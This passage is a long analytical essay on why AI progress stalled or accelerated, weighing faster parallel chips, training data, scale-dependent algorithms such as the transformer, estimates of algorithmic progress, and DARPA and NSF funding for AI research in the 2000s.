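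Researchers had known since the early 1980s that neural networks needed parallel machines. But a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and ordinary processors improved in the meantime. When they were getting 52 percent faster each year, a special chip that took three years to develop had to be 3.5 times as fast as the ordinary chips available at the start just to match those available at the end. Several of the special machines that companies did build suited Lisp and Prolog, the programming languages of rule-based AI. Neural network researchers had to wait for graphics chips, whose development video game sales had already funded.

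Software mattered in the same way. Logical rules were easy to write in Lisp and Prolog, but neural networks were awkward to program, so most neural-network researchers worked in lower-level languages. Better tools came with Matlab in 1992 and with Lush and Torch in the early 2000s.

Hooker overstates the role of hardware, though. She writes that training networks with several layers on ordinary processors "simply wasn't possible", but a cluster of 196 ordinary processors trained a sizeable network in 2000. In Intel's tests, a GPU multiplied matrices only 3.9 times as fast as a four-core processor. Hooker also compares Google's 2012 network, which used 16,000 processor cores, with a system that did the same task a year later with two cores and four GPUs. By that comparison, each GPU did the work of about 4,000 cores, whereas Intel's figure implies about 16. Newer GPUs were faster, but not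 250 times faster, so better programming and less communication between machines must explain most of the difference.

She admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Go provides a partial test. The classical way of searching a game tree is hard to divide among processors, because the program uses what it finds in one branch to decide which others to skip. Monte Carlo tree search divides much more easily, and the MoGo team ran it on 800 cores. But simulating many games at once helps the program less than simulating the same number in sequence, when it can use the results of earlier games to guide later ones. Parallel chips gave the new method an advantage, but it had already begun to win on single machines.

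Others have qualified Hooker's argument. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can also influence hardware by writing software for upcoming chips, which creates a market for them. This was hardly realistic for neural-network researchers in the 2000s, who had no commercial product to offer chip makers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that a good match between idea and chip also speeds progress by concentrating effort on what already works.

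### Missing data

A learning program can only use extra speed if it has data to learn from. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft published *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, which tested how much more training text helped programs choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text supplies examples that nobody has to label by hand, because its author has already chosen the right word. Most researchers were training on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill used up to a billion, and all four of their learning methods were still improving. They suggested that the field reconsider how it divided its money between developing algorithms and collecting text.

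Few tasks come with ready-made answers for a program to learn from. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google argued that speech recognition and translation had succeeded because people transcribe speech and translate documents every day for their own purposes, not because the tasks are easy. People mark the grammatical structure of sentences only for research, so parsers had to learn from small collections that experts had annotated by hand. They also wrote that simple models trained on enough data beat elaborate ones trained on less.

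Object recognition also lacked a ready supply of labeled pictures. The ImageNet team, led by Fei-Fei Li, took nouns from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and searched the web for pictures of each. According to the team's 2009 paper, only about one search result in ten matched the noun, so several paid workers voted on each picture. Harder categories such as "Burmese cat" needed more votes than "cat". The first release had 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 categories.

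Faster chips could do little to shorten that work. If one candidate in ten was right, finding 3.2 million good pictures required checking about 32 million candidates. At three votes per candidate and one second per vote (both invented figures), that would take one person about 13 years of full-time work. Dividing the work among thousands of people online would make it manageable.

But data was not enough either. The winner of the 2010 ImageNet contest was trained on as many pictures as the later Toronto network but made far more errors. Banko and Brill's task was also unusually well suited to simple methods, since a few neighbouring words are usually enough to make the choice.

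### What each explanation predicts about the 2000s

| Explanation | Prediction | Fits | Does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Steady small gains as chips improve | Old chess programs on new machines | The jump in Go after 2006 |
| Methods that can't use speed | Old programs gain little from new machines, and a new method brings a jump | Go; the 1996 SAT solver | Chess, where old programs did gain |
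| Parallel speed | After 2004, methods that divide easily pull ahead | Neural networks; Monte Carlo tree search | SAT solvers and chess programs, which kept improving |
| Missing data | Tasks with free answers improve, and those that need experts to label examples lag | Translation and parsing | Telephone speech after 2004 |

Faster chips bring diminishing returns in chess, where each tenfold increase in speed adds 242 Elo points. At that rate, processors that improve by 52 percent a year add 44 points a year, and those that improve by 21 percent add 20. The yearly gain from faster single cores should therefore have fallen by more than half after 2004, when chip improvement slowed. But better software more than made up for the slowdown. On the same Athlon computer, the leading programs gained more between 2005 and 2008 than in the four years before.

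The data explanation fits telephone speech recognition least well. Progress there slowed just after researchers had obtained about ten times as many recordings, and their recognisers were already statistical. The neural networks that revived the field learned from far less speech than was available by then. The limit in speech recognition was how much the older models could learn from their data.

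## Do better algorithms depend on bigger computers?

In several fields where people have measured both, algorithms improved about as fast as chips. In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson, who had questioned Moravec in 1998, asked why. Hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, which almost no other useful product had matched, yet algorithms seemed to improve at a rate within a factor of two of hardware's. In one of his examples, solving certain large systems of equations, hardware brought a 10,000-fold gain over 25 years and software brought a millionfold gain. That is about 13 doublings for hardware and 20 for software.

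Hanson found the match odd because the two kinds of work are organised differently. Huge companies with closely coordinated research make chips, while algorithms come more from many small groups that copy one another and mostly work on their own special problems. He considered whether both might improve quickly because both are digital, but many digital technologies improve more slowly. Better software tools might help both, though experts in neither field thought they contributed much. He thought the most likely explanation was that faster hardware leads to better algorithms.

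Some of the coincidence may be due to selective reporting. Hanson took much of his evidence from a draft of Grace's survey and from speedups that people had chosen to report, and such reports tend to come from fields where progress is fast.

### Two versions of the idea

Hanson first suggested that there are always many decent ideas for better algorithms, but that most are hard to explore on slow computers. Faster machines let researchers try more ideas, and a few beat the best existing method. He later added a second possibility, that people already know the better method but it needs too much computing power to run on a small machine.

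Suppose an old method needs n² steps to process n items and a new one needs 1,000 × n. A computer that can run 10,000 steps in the time available can process 100 items with the old method but only 10 with the new one. With a million steps, both methods can process 1,000 items. With 100 million, the old method can process 10,000 items and the new one 100,000. Someone who tested the new method only on the smallest computer would have good reason to reject it.

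A time-leap test can help tell the two versions apart. If faster computers only helped someone find a method, it should still work well on an old computer, but if the method needed too much computation to be practical before, its advantage should disappear there. In chess, Rybka beat its predecessors by nearly as much on the old machine as on the new one, so the computation needed to run it can't have been what delayed it. SAT solvers are a mixed case because more than half of their improvement needed both the new program and the new machine. Monte Carlo Go fits the second version better, because Brügmann had a crude form of it in 1993, when computers were too slow for it to play well.

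These tests provide less support for the first version. Even if a method works on old machines, researchers might have found it through thousands of experiments on fast ones, or they might have worked it out on paper. Watson is more direct evidence, because IBM's researchers doubted that they would have thought of many of their experiments without the computers to run them.

### Did serial algorithms slow down?

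Progress in serial hardware had slowed by 2013, but progress in parallel hardware had not. Hanson's idea therefore implied that parallel algorithms would keep improving as fast as before, while gains in serial algorithms would shrink.

Linear programming fits the serial half of the prediction. Its algorithms improved little after 2004, when single processors began to speed up more slowly. Koch and colleagues measured a ninefold gain from 2001 to 2020, which is only one doubling every six years. But the field was more than fifty years old by then, and researchers may have been running out of good ideas.

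Progress in algorithms did not slow generally soon after 2004, when growth in single-processor speed slowed. The leading chess programs gained the equivalent of about five doublings of compute between 2001 and 2008, and Stockfish gained another five between 2013 and 2021. SAT competition times fell faster between 2009 and 2011 than in the two years before, which also suggests there was no slowdown, at least in the short run. Slower growth in single-processor speed may eventually hold serial algorithms back.

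The other half of the prediction is mainly about neural networks, the most important algorithms that run well on parallel chips. Checking it requires a measure of their progress.

### How to measure progress in a neural network

Language models are neural networks that predict text, and their performance is usually measured by loss. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.3.

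Training with more compute lowers the loss along a fairly smooth curve. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article from a research group that tracks AI trends, describes better software as a shift of this curve to the left, so that a model reaches the same level with less compute. The size of the shift is the compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it as a function f(C), such that

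new method with compute C / f(C) performs as well as old method with compute C

If f(C) is 4, the new method needs a quarter as much compute as the old one. In the invented example above, the old method takes 100 million steps to handle 10,000 items and the new one takes 10 million, so the gain is 10. When the old method takes a million steps, the gain is 1. When it takes 10,000, the gain is 0.1, which means the new method needs ten times as much compute. A single number describes the improvement only if f is the same at every scale.

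The first well-known estimate came in 2020, when Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the compute needed to match the 2012 winner of the ImageNet image-recognition contest had fallen 44-fold by 2019. Moore's law would give about an 11-fold improvement over the same seven years.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to hundreds of published systems. The model predicts loss from network size, amount of training text and date, and they counted the effect of date as algorithmic progress. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Training compute grew about 10 million-fold over roughly the same period, so even on this generous estimate, better methods contributed fewer doublings than bigger training runs did.

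Estimates that use benchmark scores instead of loss are higher. In December 2025 Ho and colleagues put the gain at about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The same month, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated that the compute needed to match an earlier model fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. That figure includes post-training, when developers take a model that has learned to predict text and teach it to reason, write code and follow instructions. It also depends heavily on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers probably used a lot of compute to make up for less efficient methods, which made it easier for later models to match them with less.

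| Estimate | Years covered | What the newer system had to match | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | 2012–2019 | Image recognition at the 2012 level | 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | Loss on text | 2.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | 2012–2023 | Loss on text | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues (December 2025) | Up to 2025 | Benchmark scores | About 6 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* (2025) | 2023–2025 | Benchmark scores, with post-training | 16–60 |

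Each row of the table measures something different, so the apparent acceleration may not be real. Even the two rows for loss are not quite comparable. At 2.8 times a year, a 22,000-fold gain would take a little under ten years, but Gundlach and colleagues spread that gain over eleven, which works out to 2.5 times a year.

All of these rates are faster than Moore's law, which is a factor of about 1.4 a year. Neural networks therefore improved at least as fast as Hanson predicted for parallel algorithms. But they also attracted far more researchers and money after 2012, so their fast improvement is weak evidence that the chips caused it.

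### Where the 22,000-fold gain came from

Gundlach and colleagues tested which inventions had produced that gain. They took a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and replaced one modern part at a time with an older one. They then measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. The parts included activation functions, ways of telling the network where each word stands in the text, and rules for adjusting the weights. Most of the newer parts reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

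The combined savings were also smaller than the individual gains implied. Multiplying those gains, including the gain from adopting the transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but together they gave only 7.9-fold. Adding up the improvements claimed in separate papers will therefore overstate the total, much as Armstrong and colleagues found for search engines.

That left a gap between about 8 and 22,000. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, such as better training text, raised the small-scale total to about 76. The team attributes the rest of the gap to some improvements that help much more on large computers.

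They tested this by training transformers and LSTMs of many sizes. An LSTM is an older network, from 1997, that reads a text in order and carries a running memory of it. A transformer, which dates from 2017, can look directly at any earlier word. For both, the loss L follows

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

where 1.9 is their estimate of how unpredictable the text is even to a perfect model, and A and α depend on the type of network. They measured α as 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A larger α means that the loss falls faster as compute grows.

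The difference in α looks small but has a large effect. Lowering the loss from 3.4 to 2.5 above the floor requires multiplying compute by (3.4 ÷ 2.5)^(1/α), which is about 27 for the transformer and 98 for the LSTM. The transformer's advantage therefore grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold between those two points. Extending the lines to the compute that researchers used in 2017 gives a 77-fold advantage.

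The smaller changes since 2017 depended much less on scale. When the group put four old parts back into the transformer at once, the scaling exponent α fell only from 0.093 to 0.089. With a difference that small, a millionfold increase in compute would not quite double the efficiency gain from the newer parts.

The second improvement that grew with scale was a better rule for dividing extra compute between a larger network and more text. Under a rule published in 2020, developers with 100 times the compute would train a network about 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that both should grow about tenfold. The earlier rule had come from small experiments, where the mistake made little difference.

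| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023's compute | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of network size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else in the total | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | About 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent improvements thus make up 88 percent of the gain, counted in doublings. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data and many minor inventions might fill that gap, or the larger figure might be too high. (Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that it is about ten times too high, because the more efficient models also tended to be the larger ones.)

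The total of 3,360 is very uncertain. The largest networks in these experiments had 29 million weights, and the final runs together took three days on eight graphics chips, so the estimate for 2023 comes from extending the lines across several powers of ten. If the gap between the two values of α were up to a quarter smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the lines fixed to the measured loss at 10^16 operations. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune transformers and much less time on large LSTMs, which may make the LSTM look worse than it is.

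In an independent assessment, *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, nevertheless considers this good evidence that scale-dependent methods are very important. It quotes a 91-fold advantage for the transformer in 2017, which a revision of the paper later reduced to 77-fold. The estimate by Ho and colleagues for the same step varies even more between sources. One version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives 7.2-fold, with a 95 percent range of 3.3 to 45.7, while Gundlach and colleagues cite it as 60-fold.

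### What this means for small computers

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress since 2012 might come to only 20-fold at a scale of about 10^16 operations, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law provides in a decade. A desktop processor of 2000, at 0.83 billion operations per second, would have taken more than four months to do 10^16 operations. On that computer, the methods that later brought a gain in the thousands would have looked like an ordinary decade of software improvement.

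Most experiments are much shorter than four months. The two fitted lines cross at roughly 10^13 operations, which the same processor could do in about three hours. Nobody measured the networks at that scale, and the lines may bend before that point. But if they stay straight, a researcher who tried a transformer for an afternoon in 2000 would have seen no advantage over an LSTM and might have given up on it.

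This adds to Hanson's two versions. A faster machine lets researchers try more ideas in the same time, but it also changes which ideas appear to work. For example, researchers could discover the mistake in the spending rule of 2020 only by training many large networks, and the mistake mattered much only at that scale. The transformer also doesn't fit the version in which a known method waits for a cheap enough machine, because nobody had invented it yet.

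When methods depend on scale, the speed of progress also depends on which algorithm they are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use "mixture of experts", a design in which only some parts of the network run for each word. Although nobody invents anything new during the series, the models' efficiency grows by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but remains twice that of ordinary transformers throughout.

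The distortion is smaller over short periods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a company that trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If matching the second model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 operations, the methods seem to have improved 3.3-fold. A fairer test is to train a model with the new methods and only 10^25 operations. In the example, the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that model, a 2.5-fold gain, so only a minority of the apparent progress came from the bigger computer. Davidson thinks AI companies measure progress in roughly this way, every few months, so their figures should exaggerate much less than comparisons with the LSTMs of 2012.

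Hanson concluded that if algorithms depend on hardware, a program that improves its own algorithms is less likely to make huge gains without new machines. Davidson agrees that this dependence makes such gains less likely but expects the effect to be small.

### Byrnes's reanalysis

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that progress in the core methods of language models has been slow, apart from the transformer and the corrected spending rule. He estimates that the other improvements in these methods add up to probably less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues for this part, and he says that he is not an expert and wrote the post quickly. His main contribution is to separate several things that people call algorithmic progress.

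One of them is the work of fitting a program to its hardware. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40 percent. Its engineers then rewrite the software and get back to 60. They could report a 1.5-fold gain from software, but an outsider would see that the company has more chips and uses them exactly as efficiently as before. Counting both the new chips and the 1.5-fold gain would count the same improvement twice.

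Another is better training data. Byrnes illustrates its importance with nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy. It matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests but cost about $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might consist of

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning methods) × 2.5 (better fit to the hardware) × 8 (better text) = 600

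These factors are guesses, chosen to show that the total is compatible with his account, so they are not evidence for it. But the comparison shows how easily someone could mistake a 600-fold saving for progress in algorithms alone.

Several readers disagreed with him. One listed more than a dozen methods in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and estimated that one of them, a new rule for adjusting weights, gives about a twofold improvement by itself. A member of Gundlach's team replied that the paper covered only progress up to mid-2023. That is a fair defence, but it means the paper can't show that progress has been slow since then.

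The same reader pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, reached a given score on a language test with about a tenth of the compute that two model families from 2023 needed. The reader presented this as a large gain from methods. Byrnes answered that Gopher was trained on about twenty times as much text from books. Both explanations are possible, and neither the reader nor Byrnes settled the question with an experiment.

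Another reply questioned whether the method of Ho and colleagues confuses scale with time. Their dataset included models of different sizes from the same years, which in principle lets them separate the effects of scale and time. In practice, newer models were usually also larger, so the method separates these effects poorly. According to Byrnes, lead author Anson Ho later accepted the main point about scale-dependent improvements, with some reservations.

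A different objection was that credit often can't be divided between data and methods. For example, models now learn to reason by practising on problems with checkable answers, but the problems and the training method would each be useless without the other. The same difficulty arises in a time-leap test when neither the new program nor the new machine helps much alone.

### The evidence of late 2026

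In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), which gives OpenAI's own figures for the loss of its models before post-training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to these models' results on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token grew by about 2 percent a year before February 2026 and about 17 percent a year afterward.

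The record does not show whether algorithms or compute caused the change. gw (2026) suggests a mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had failed for two years to make this first stage of training larger. When it solved the problem, two years of research and unused computing power took effect at about the same time. If that is right, the jump is a small example of the hardware overhang that Shulman and Sandberg described.

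The flat part of the record is just as relevant to the complaints of 2010. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years through post-training and longer reasoning, which this measure leaves out, so someone who followed only loss would have concluded that the models had stalled. Mowshowitz also mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens and that the test sample was small, so parts of the curve may be misleading.

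In December, Kaplan (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable at the time. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that this figure includes post-training. Outside estimates had shown compute growing much faster. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimated that training compute for leading language models was growing fivefold a year.

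Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because a company can train its final model with a modest amount of compute after using far more on the experiments that showed how to do it. That is Hanson's first version of the idea, and Kaplan can see how much compute his company uses for both. But the company has an interest in how outsiders and regulators see its use of compute.

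Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this relationship:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling the research compute without adding researchers makes progress 1.37 times as fast, and ten times the compute makes it 2.8 times as fast. METR attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI, but Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half if Anthropic expanded its research computers to keep up with its faster researchers. The exponents come from another analyst's model, not a controlled experiment, so they illustrate Hanson's idea more than they test it.

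### Sending chips or papers back to 2008

Suppose someone could send AI researchers in 2008 either modern chips or modern research papers. If hardware is the main limit on progress in algorithms, the chips should help them more.

The papers would have been useful immediately for speech recognition. At the speed Intel measured for the GTX 280, a graphics card released in June 2008, a deep network could have made one pass through the 309 hours of telephone calls in about a day. Researchers who had read the 2011 papers could have reproduced the results within months. Training the 2012 ImageNet network would have taken about two weeks at full speed, and probably longer in practice, but the ImageNet picture collection did not exist until 2009.

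A determined laboratory could perhaps have trained a simple language model, something like GPT-2, by 2010. Nanochat trains for three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, each with a theoretical speed of about 10^15 operations per second. If the program uses 40 percent of that speed, the total is about 3.5 × 10^19 operations. One GTX 280 would have needed three years. Ten would have needed less than four months, although each had only about a gigabyte of memory and passing data between them would have added a lot of time. No laboratory could have trained a leading model of 2026, because the fastest supercomputer of 2008 did about 10^15 operations per second and would have taken some 3,000 years to do the 10^26 operations required.

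Modern chips would have helped some methods of 2008 much more than others. An H100 used at 40 percent of its theoretical speed is about 4,000 times as fast as the four-core processor in Intel's tests. With that speedup, a basic support vector machine could train on only 16 to 65 times as many examples in the same time. Neural networks would have gained much more.

The lines that Gundlach and colleagues fitted allow a rough time-leap test for language. Take ten GTX 280 cards running for nearly four months as the compute of 2008, and the 1.3 × 10^22 operations that they use for 2023 as the modern amount. The lines then give these losses above the floor of 1.9:

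| | Compute of 2008 | Compute of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Modern transformer | 1.3 | 0.8 |

By this calculation, the papers and the computers would help equally, and having both would help more than having either alone. The tie depends on having ten cards. With only one, the papers alone would bring the loss only to 1.6, and the computers would help more. The calculation also overstates what researchers could have done in 2008, because Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTM with modern text and a modern rule for adjusting the weights. It also extends both lines far beyond the largest networks they trained.

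But the table assumes that the recipients of the chips would have gone on using LSTMs, when they could also have used the chips to look for better methods. An H100 could finish the training run of the 2012 ImageNet network in about 20 minutes, so the 40 or so runs that fitted into the Toronto group's eight months would have taken less than a day. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom Byrnes quotes, thought it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and general software of 2017, could nearly match the state of the art in three years. Byrnes is more cautious, because a new kind of method may be much harder to find than a better version of an old one.

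Nobody can give the researchers of 2008 modern chips and see what they discover, but the history of deep learning offers some support for the view that the chips would have helped them develop some of the later algorithms. ReLUs and dropout are simple enough to explain in a sentence, and researchers established their value in large networks once they could train such networks in days. The transformer might have taken much longer to find, even with the chips to test it. Having the later papers instead would have given the 2008 researchers more computing power only if they had used the papers to persuade someone to pay for it.

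## Did money, staffing and research fashion hold algorithms back?

Faster chips are of little use to researchers who can't get funding to try their ideas. In the 2000s, many American computer scientists thought their main sponsor had lost interest in long-term research, and a few said their colleagues rejected good ideas because they were unfashionable.

### DARPA and the universities

*The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S.*, the record of a 2005 House Science Committee hearing, has the most detailed figures on federal funding. In fiscal 2004, federal agencies gave universities about $1.1 billion for research in mathematics and computer science, about 85 percent of it from DARPA and the National Science Foundation. Between fiscal 2001 and 2004, DARPA's total spending on computer science rose from $546 million to $583 million, but the amount going to universities fell from $214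 million to $123 million. Funding for university work on "intelligent software", the category closest to AI, fell from about $28 million to about $8 million.

DARPA explained that last cut by saying that intelligent software had matured beyond the research stage. *Computing Research Gains Congressional Focus* (Harsha, 2005) lists this among five reasons for the overall decline, along with a shift to classified work, from which universities received nothing. The claim looks premature, since a leading question-answering program of the period could answer only 13 percent of *Jeopardy!* clues.

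Researchers also complained about deadlines. DARPA reviewed projects every 12 to 18 months to decide whether to keep funding them. The Defense Science Board objected, in a report quoted in CRA's *Defense Science Board on the Impact of Changes to DARPA IT R&D* (2005), that DARPA had shortened projects to 18 to 24 months. Such a schedule would have been hard for research on deep neural networks, because five years passed between Hinton's pretraining method of 2006 and the large gains on telephone speech. A project would have faced at least three reviews in that time with only modest results to show.

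Anthony Tether, DARPA's director, told the committee that the agency still paid for radical ideas and that its total funding for universities was roughly constant. He suggested that computer scientists were getting a smaller share because more of the work now combined several disciplines. He added that the critics had never identified what research was not being done.

Universities also worked as subcontractors to companies. IEEE Spectrum's *US Defense Dollars for Computer Science Plunge* reports that DARPA's funding of university computer science, including subcontracts and classified work, fell from $215 million in 2002 to $161 million in 2004. The drop was 25 percent, compared with 41 percent excluding them.

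Meanwhile, NSF's computing budget doubled between 1999 and 2005, to nearly $500 million. The increase of about $250 million was much larger than DARPA's cut, although not all of it went to research. Grants did not become easier to get, because the number of proposals more than doubled between 2000 and 2004, and by then only 16 percent succeeded. Universities therefore had more federal money for computing than before, but less of it came from DARPA, the agency known for backing large, risky projects.

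### DARPA's own AI projects

DARPA was spending heavily on AI under the name of cognitive computing, a programme to build machines that reason and learn from experience. The Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2005) lists $149.8 million for the programme in 2005 and a planned $309.2 million for 2011. Congress then cut $41.2 million from the 2007 budget. According to the department's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2007), the plan for 2011 had fallen to $219.2 million, and some of the more mature work was moving into military command systems. Funding for AI was still growing, but by less than DARPA had hoped.

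The best-known part was CALO, an office assistant meant to learn from its user. SRI's *Artificial intelligence* describes it as a five-year, $150 million project with more than 300 researchers at 22 institutions. That averages $30 million a year, more than universities had received for all intelligent software in 2001. The work led to Siri, but not to the neural networks that later transformed speech and vision.

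Short deadlines also sometimes worked well. DARPA offered $2 million for the 2005 desert race, and 195 teams entered, 35 of them from universities. The software for Stanley, the winning car, took much less than two years to develop. A prize like this is more useful for problems that existing ideas can nearly solve than for those where nobody yet knows which idea will work.

Company spending on AI is harder to trace because firms seldom published it. Fortner reported in 2010 that Microsoft had shelved MindNet, a project on word meanings, in 2005, and that none of its speech group's projects still aimed at human-level recognition. But this outsider's list of official projects evidently missed important work, since Seide, Li and Yu, whose deep network cut errors in transcribing telephone calls by about a third in 2011, worked at Microsoft.

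### What happened to EARS?

The dates don't fit Fortner's further claim that DARPA "declared victory and withdrew" from conversational speech after accuracy levelled off. He put the plateau in 2001, and DARPA started EARS, its largest push on conversational speech, in 2002.

EARS ended early, though. Woodland notes that DARPA's decisions on whether to continue the programme depended on its five-year targets for cutting errors. Even in 2004, the best year on record, the leading teams cut telephone-speech errors by 21 to 23 percent, short of the required 27 percent a year. Missing the target may have ended the programme, but DARPA's later budget described EARS as a success to build on.

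The Department of Defense kept funding speech and language research. Its *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2005) lists $43.5 million in fiscal 2004 for the budget line that contained EARS. The 2006 sheet shows that a programme called GALE had replaced EARS and that the line was due to reach $63.1 million in 2007. GALE was supposed to turn foreign speech and text into English with 95 percent accuracy and pick out the information military users needed. Its researchers still worked on speech recognition, including better ways to train the models of speech sounds.

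English telephone conversation therefore stopped being a goal, and NIST stopped testing it around the same time. This could have slowed progress on the task, but the end of the tests also removed the measurements that would show whether it did.

### Speech and biometrics as a test

Biometrics identifies people by physical features such as fingerprints, irises or faces. In 2011 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that Defense Department funding for biometrics would rise from $376.8 million in fiscal 2007 to $769.7 million in 2011. If money drove progress, face recognition should have improved faster than speech recognition did without EARS.

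Most of the biometrics money was for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and little of it was for research. FCW's *DOD surges on biometrics* (2007) describes more than $320 million in war funds for connecting the tools and databases that troops in Iraq used to track extremists. The Department of Defense's *Biometrics Science and Technology* budget gives a separate research line, which makes for a fairer comparison with DARPA's language project. (The language project includes GALE and portable translators. Its figures from 2007 on are plans from February 2006.)

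| Fiscal year | All Defense biometrics | Biometrics research line | DARPA language project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $376.8m | $0 | $83.9m |
| 2008 | $494.3m | $8.0m | $85.5m |
| 2009 | $587.0m | $10.6m | $81.2m |
| 2010 | $663.0m | $11.3m | $80.6m |
| 2011 | $769.7m | $12.1m | $80.6m |

The research line equaled less than 2 percent of the biometrics total in every year. Other budgets probably also paid for some face recognition research, but on these figures speech and language research was better funded than face recognition research.

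The timing of the budgets also makes them a poor test of whether money helped. Face-recognition errors fell steeply between 1993 and 2006, before the first budget in the table. Speech recognition improved markedly in 2003 and 2004, during EARS, which fits the idea that money helped. But the largest improvement came in 2011, well after EARS had ended.

Even with perfect budget data, comparing two fields could not show whether funding drove progress. Face recognition may be an easier problem than conversation, and a falling error rate attracts buyers, so progress can bring in money as well as result from it. A better test would compare how error rates in many fields changed a few years after their research budgets changed.

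### How many people were working on AI?

A shortage of researchers is an unlikely explanation, because the field grew quickly in the 2000s. According to the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*, the number of AI conference papers increased fourfold between 2000 and 2019 but grew only 9% after 2010, so it must have risen about 3.7-fold in the 2000s.

A different database shows slower growth. AI's share of all peer-reviewed publications rose from 0.82 percent in 2000 to 1.3 percent in 2011 and 3.8 percent in 2019, while the number of AI publications grew nearly 12-fold between 2000 and 2019. These figures imply that scientific publishing as a whole grew about 2.6-fold over those 19 years. If that growth was steady, AI publications increased about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2011.

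MIRI, the research institute that published Grace's survey, found that about 10 percent of computer science publications between 2005 and 2010 were on AI, roughly the same share as in the fifteen years before, so AI was not drawing people away from the rest of computing. But computer science as a whole was growing. The 24 leading US departments added nearly 300 faculty members between 1999 and 2004, an increase of 27 percent.

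Papers are a crude measure of effort. Researchers can split the same work into more papers, and search-engine studies from the period show that a hundred papers can report improvements without raising the best score. Grace points out that effort is generally harder to measure than results. Even when one person owns a chess program, it is unclear how many hours that person spends on it or how many of its ideas come from other programmers.

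Still, the conference figures suggest that what researchers worked on mattered more than how many of them there were. The number of papers more than tripled in the decade of the complaints but hardly changed in the next one, when vision and speech improved much faster.

### The standing of neural networks

In his lecture for the 2018 Turing Award, which he shared, Hinton recalled reviewers dismissing neural-network research. In 2007, he said, the machine learning conference NIPS turned down a paper on deep learning because it had already accepted one. In 2009 a reviewer told Yoshua Bengio, another neural-network researcher, that such papers had no place at ICML, a rival conference. In 2010 a reviewer for the main computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun that beat the best earlier results, objecting that the program had learned everything from data and so revealed nothing about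 vision.

In 2012, LeCun withdrew another paper from the vision conference to protest the reviews it received. The paper described a program that labelled every part of a scene, had set records on standard tests and ran much faster than its competitors. ICML accepted the paper that year, a few months before the Toronto network won the ImageNet contest.

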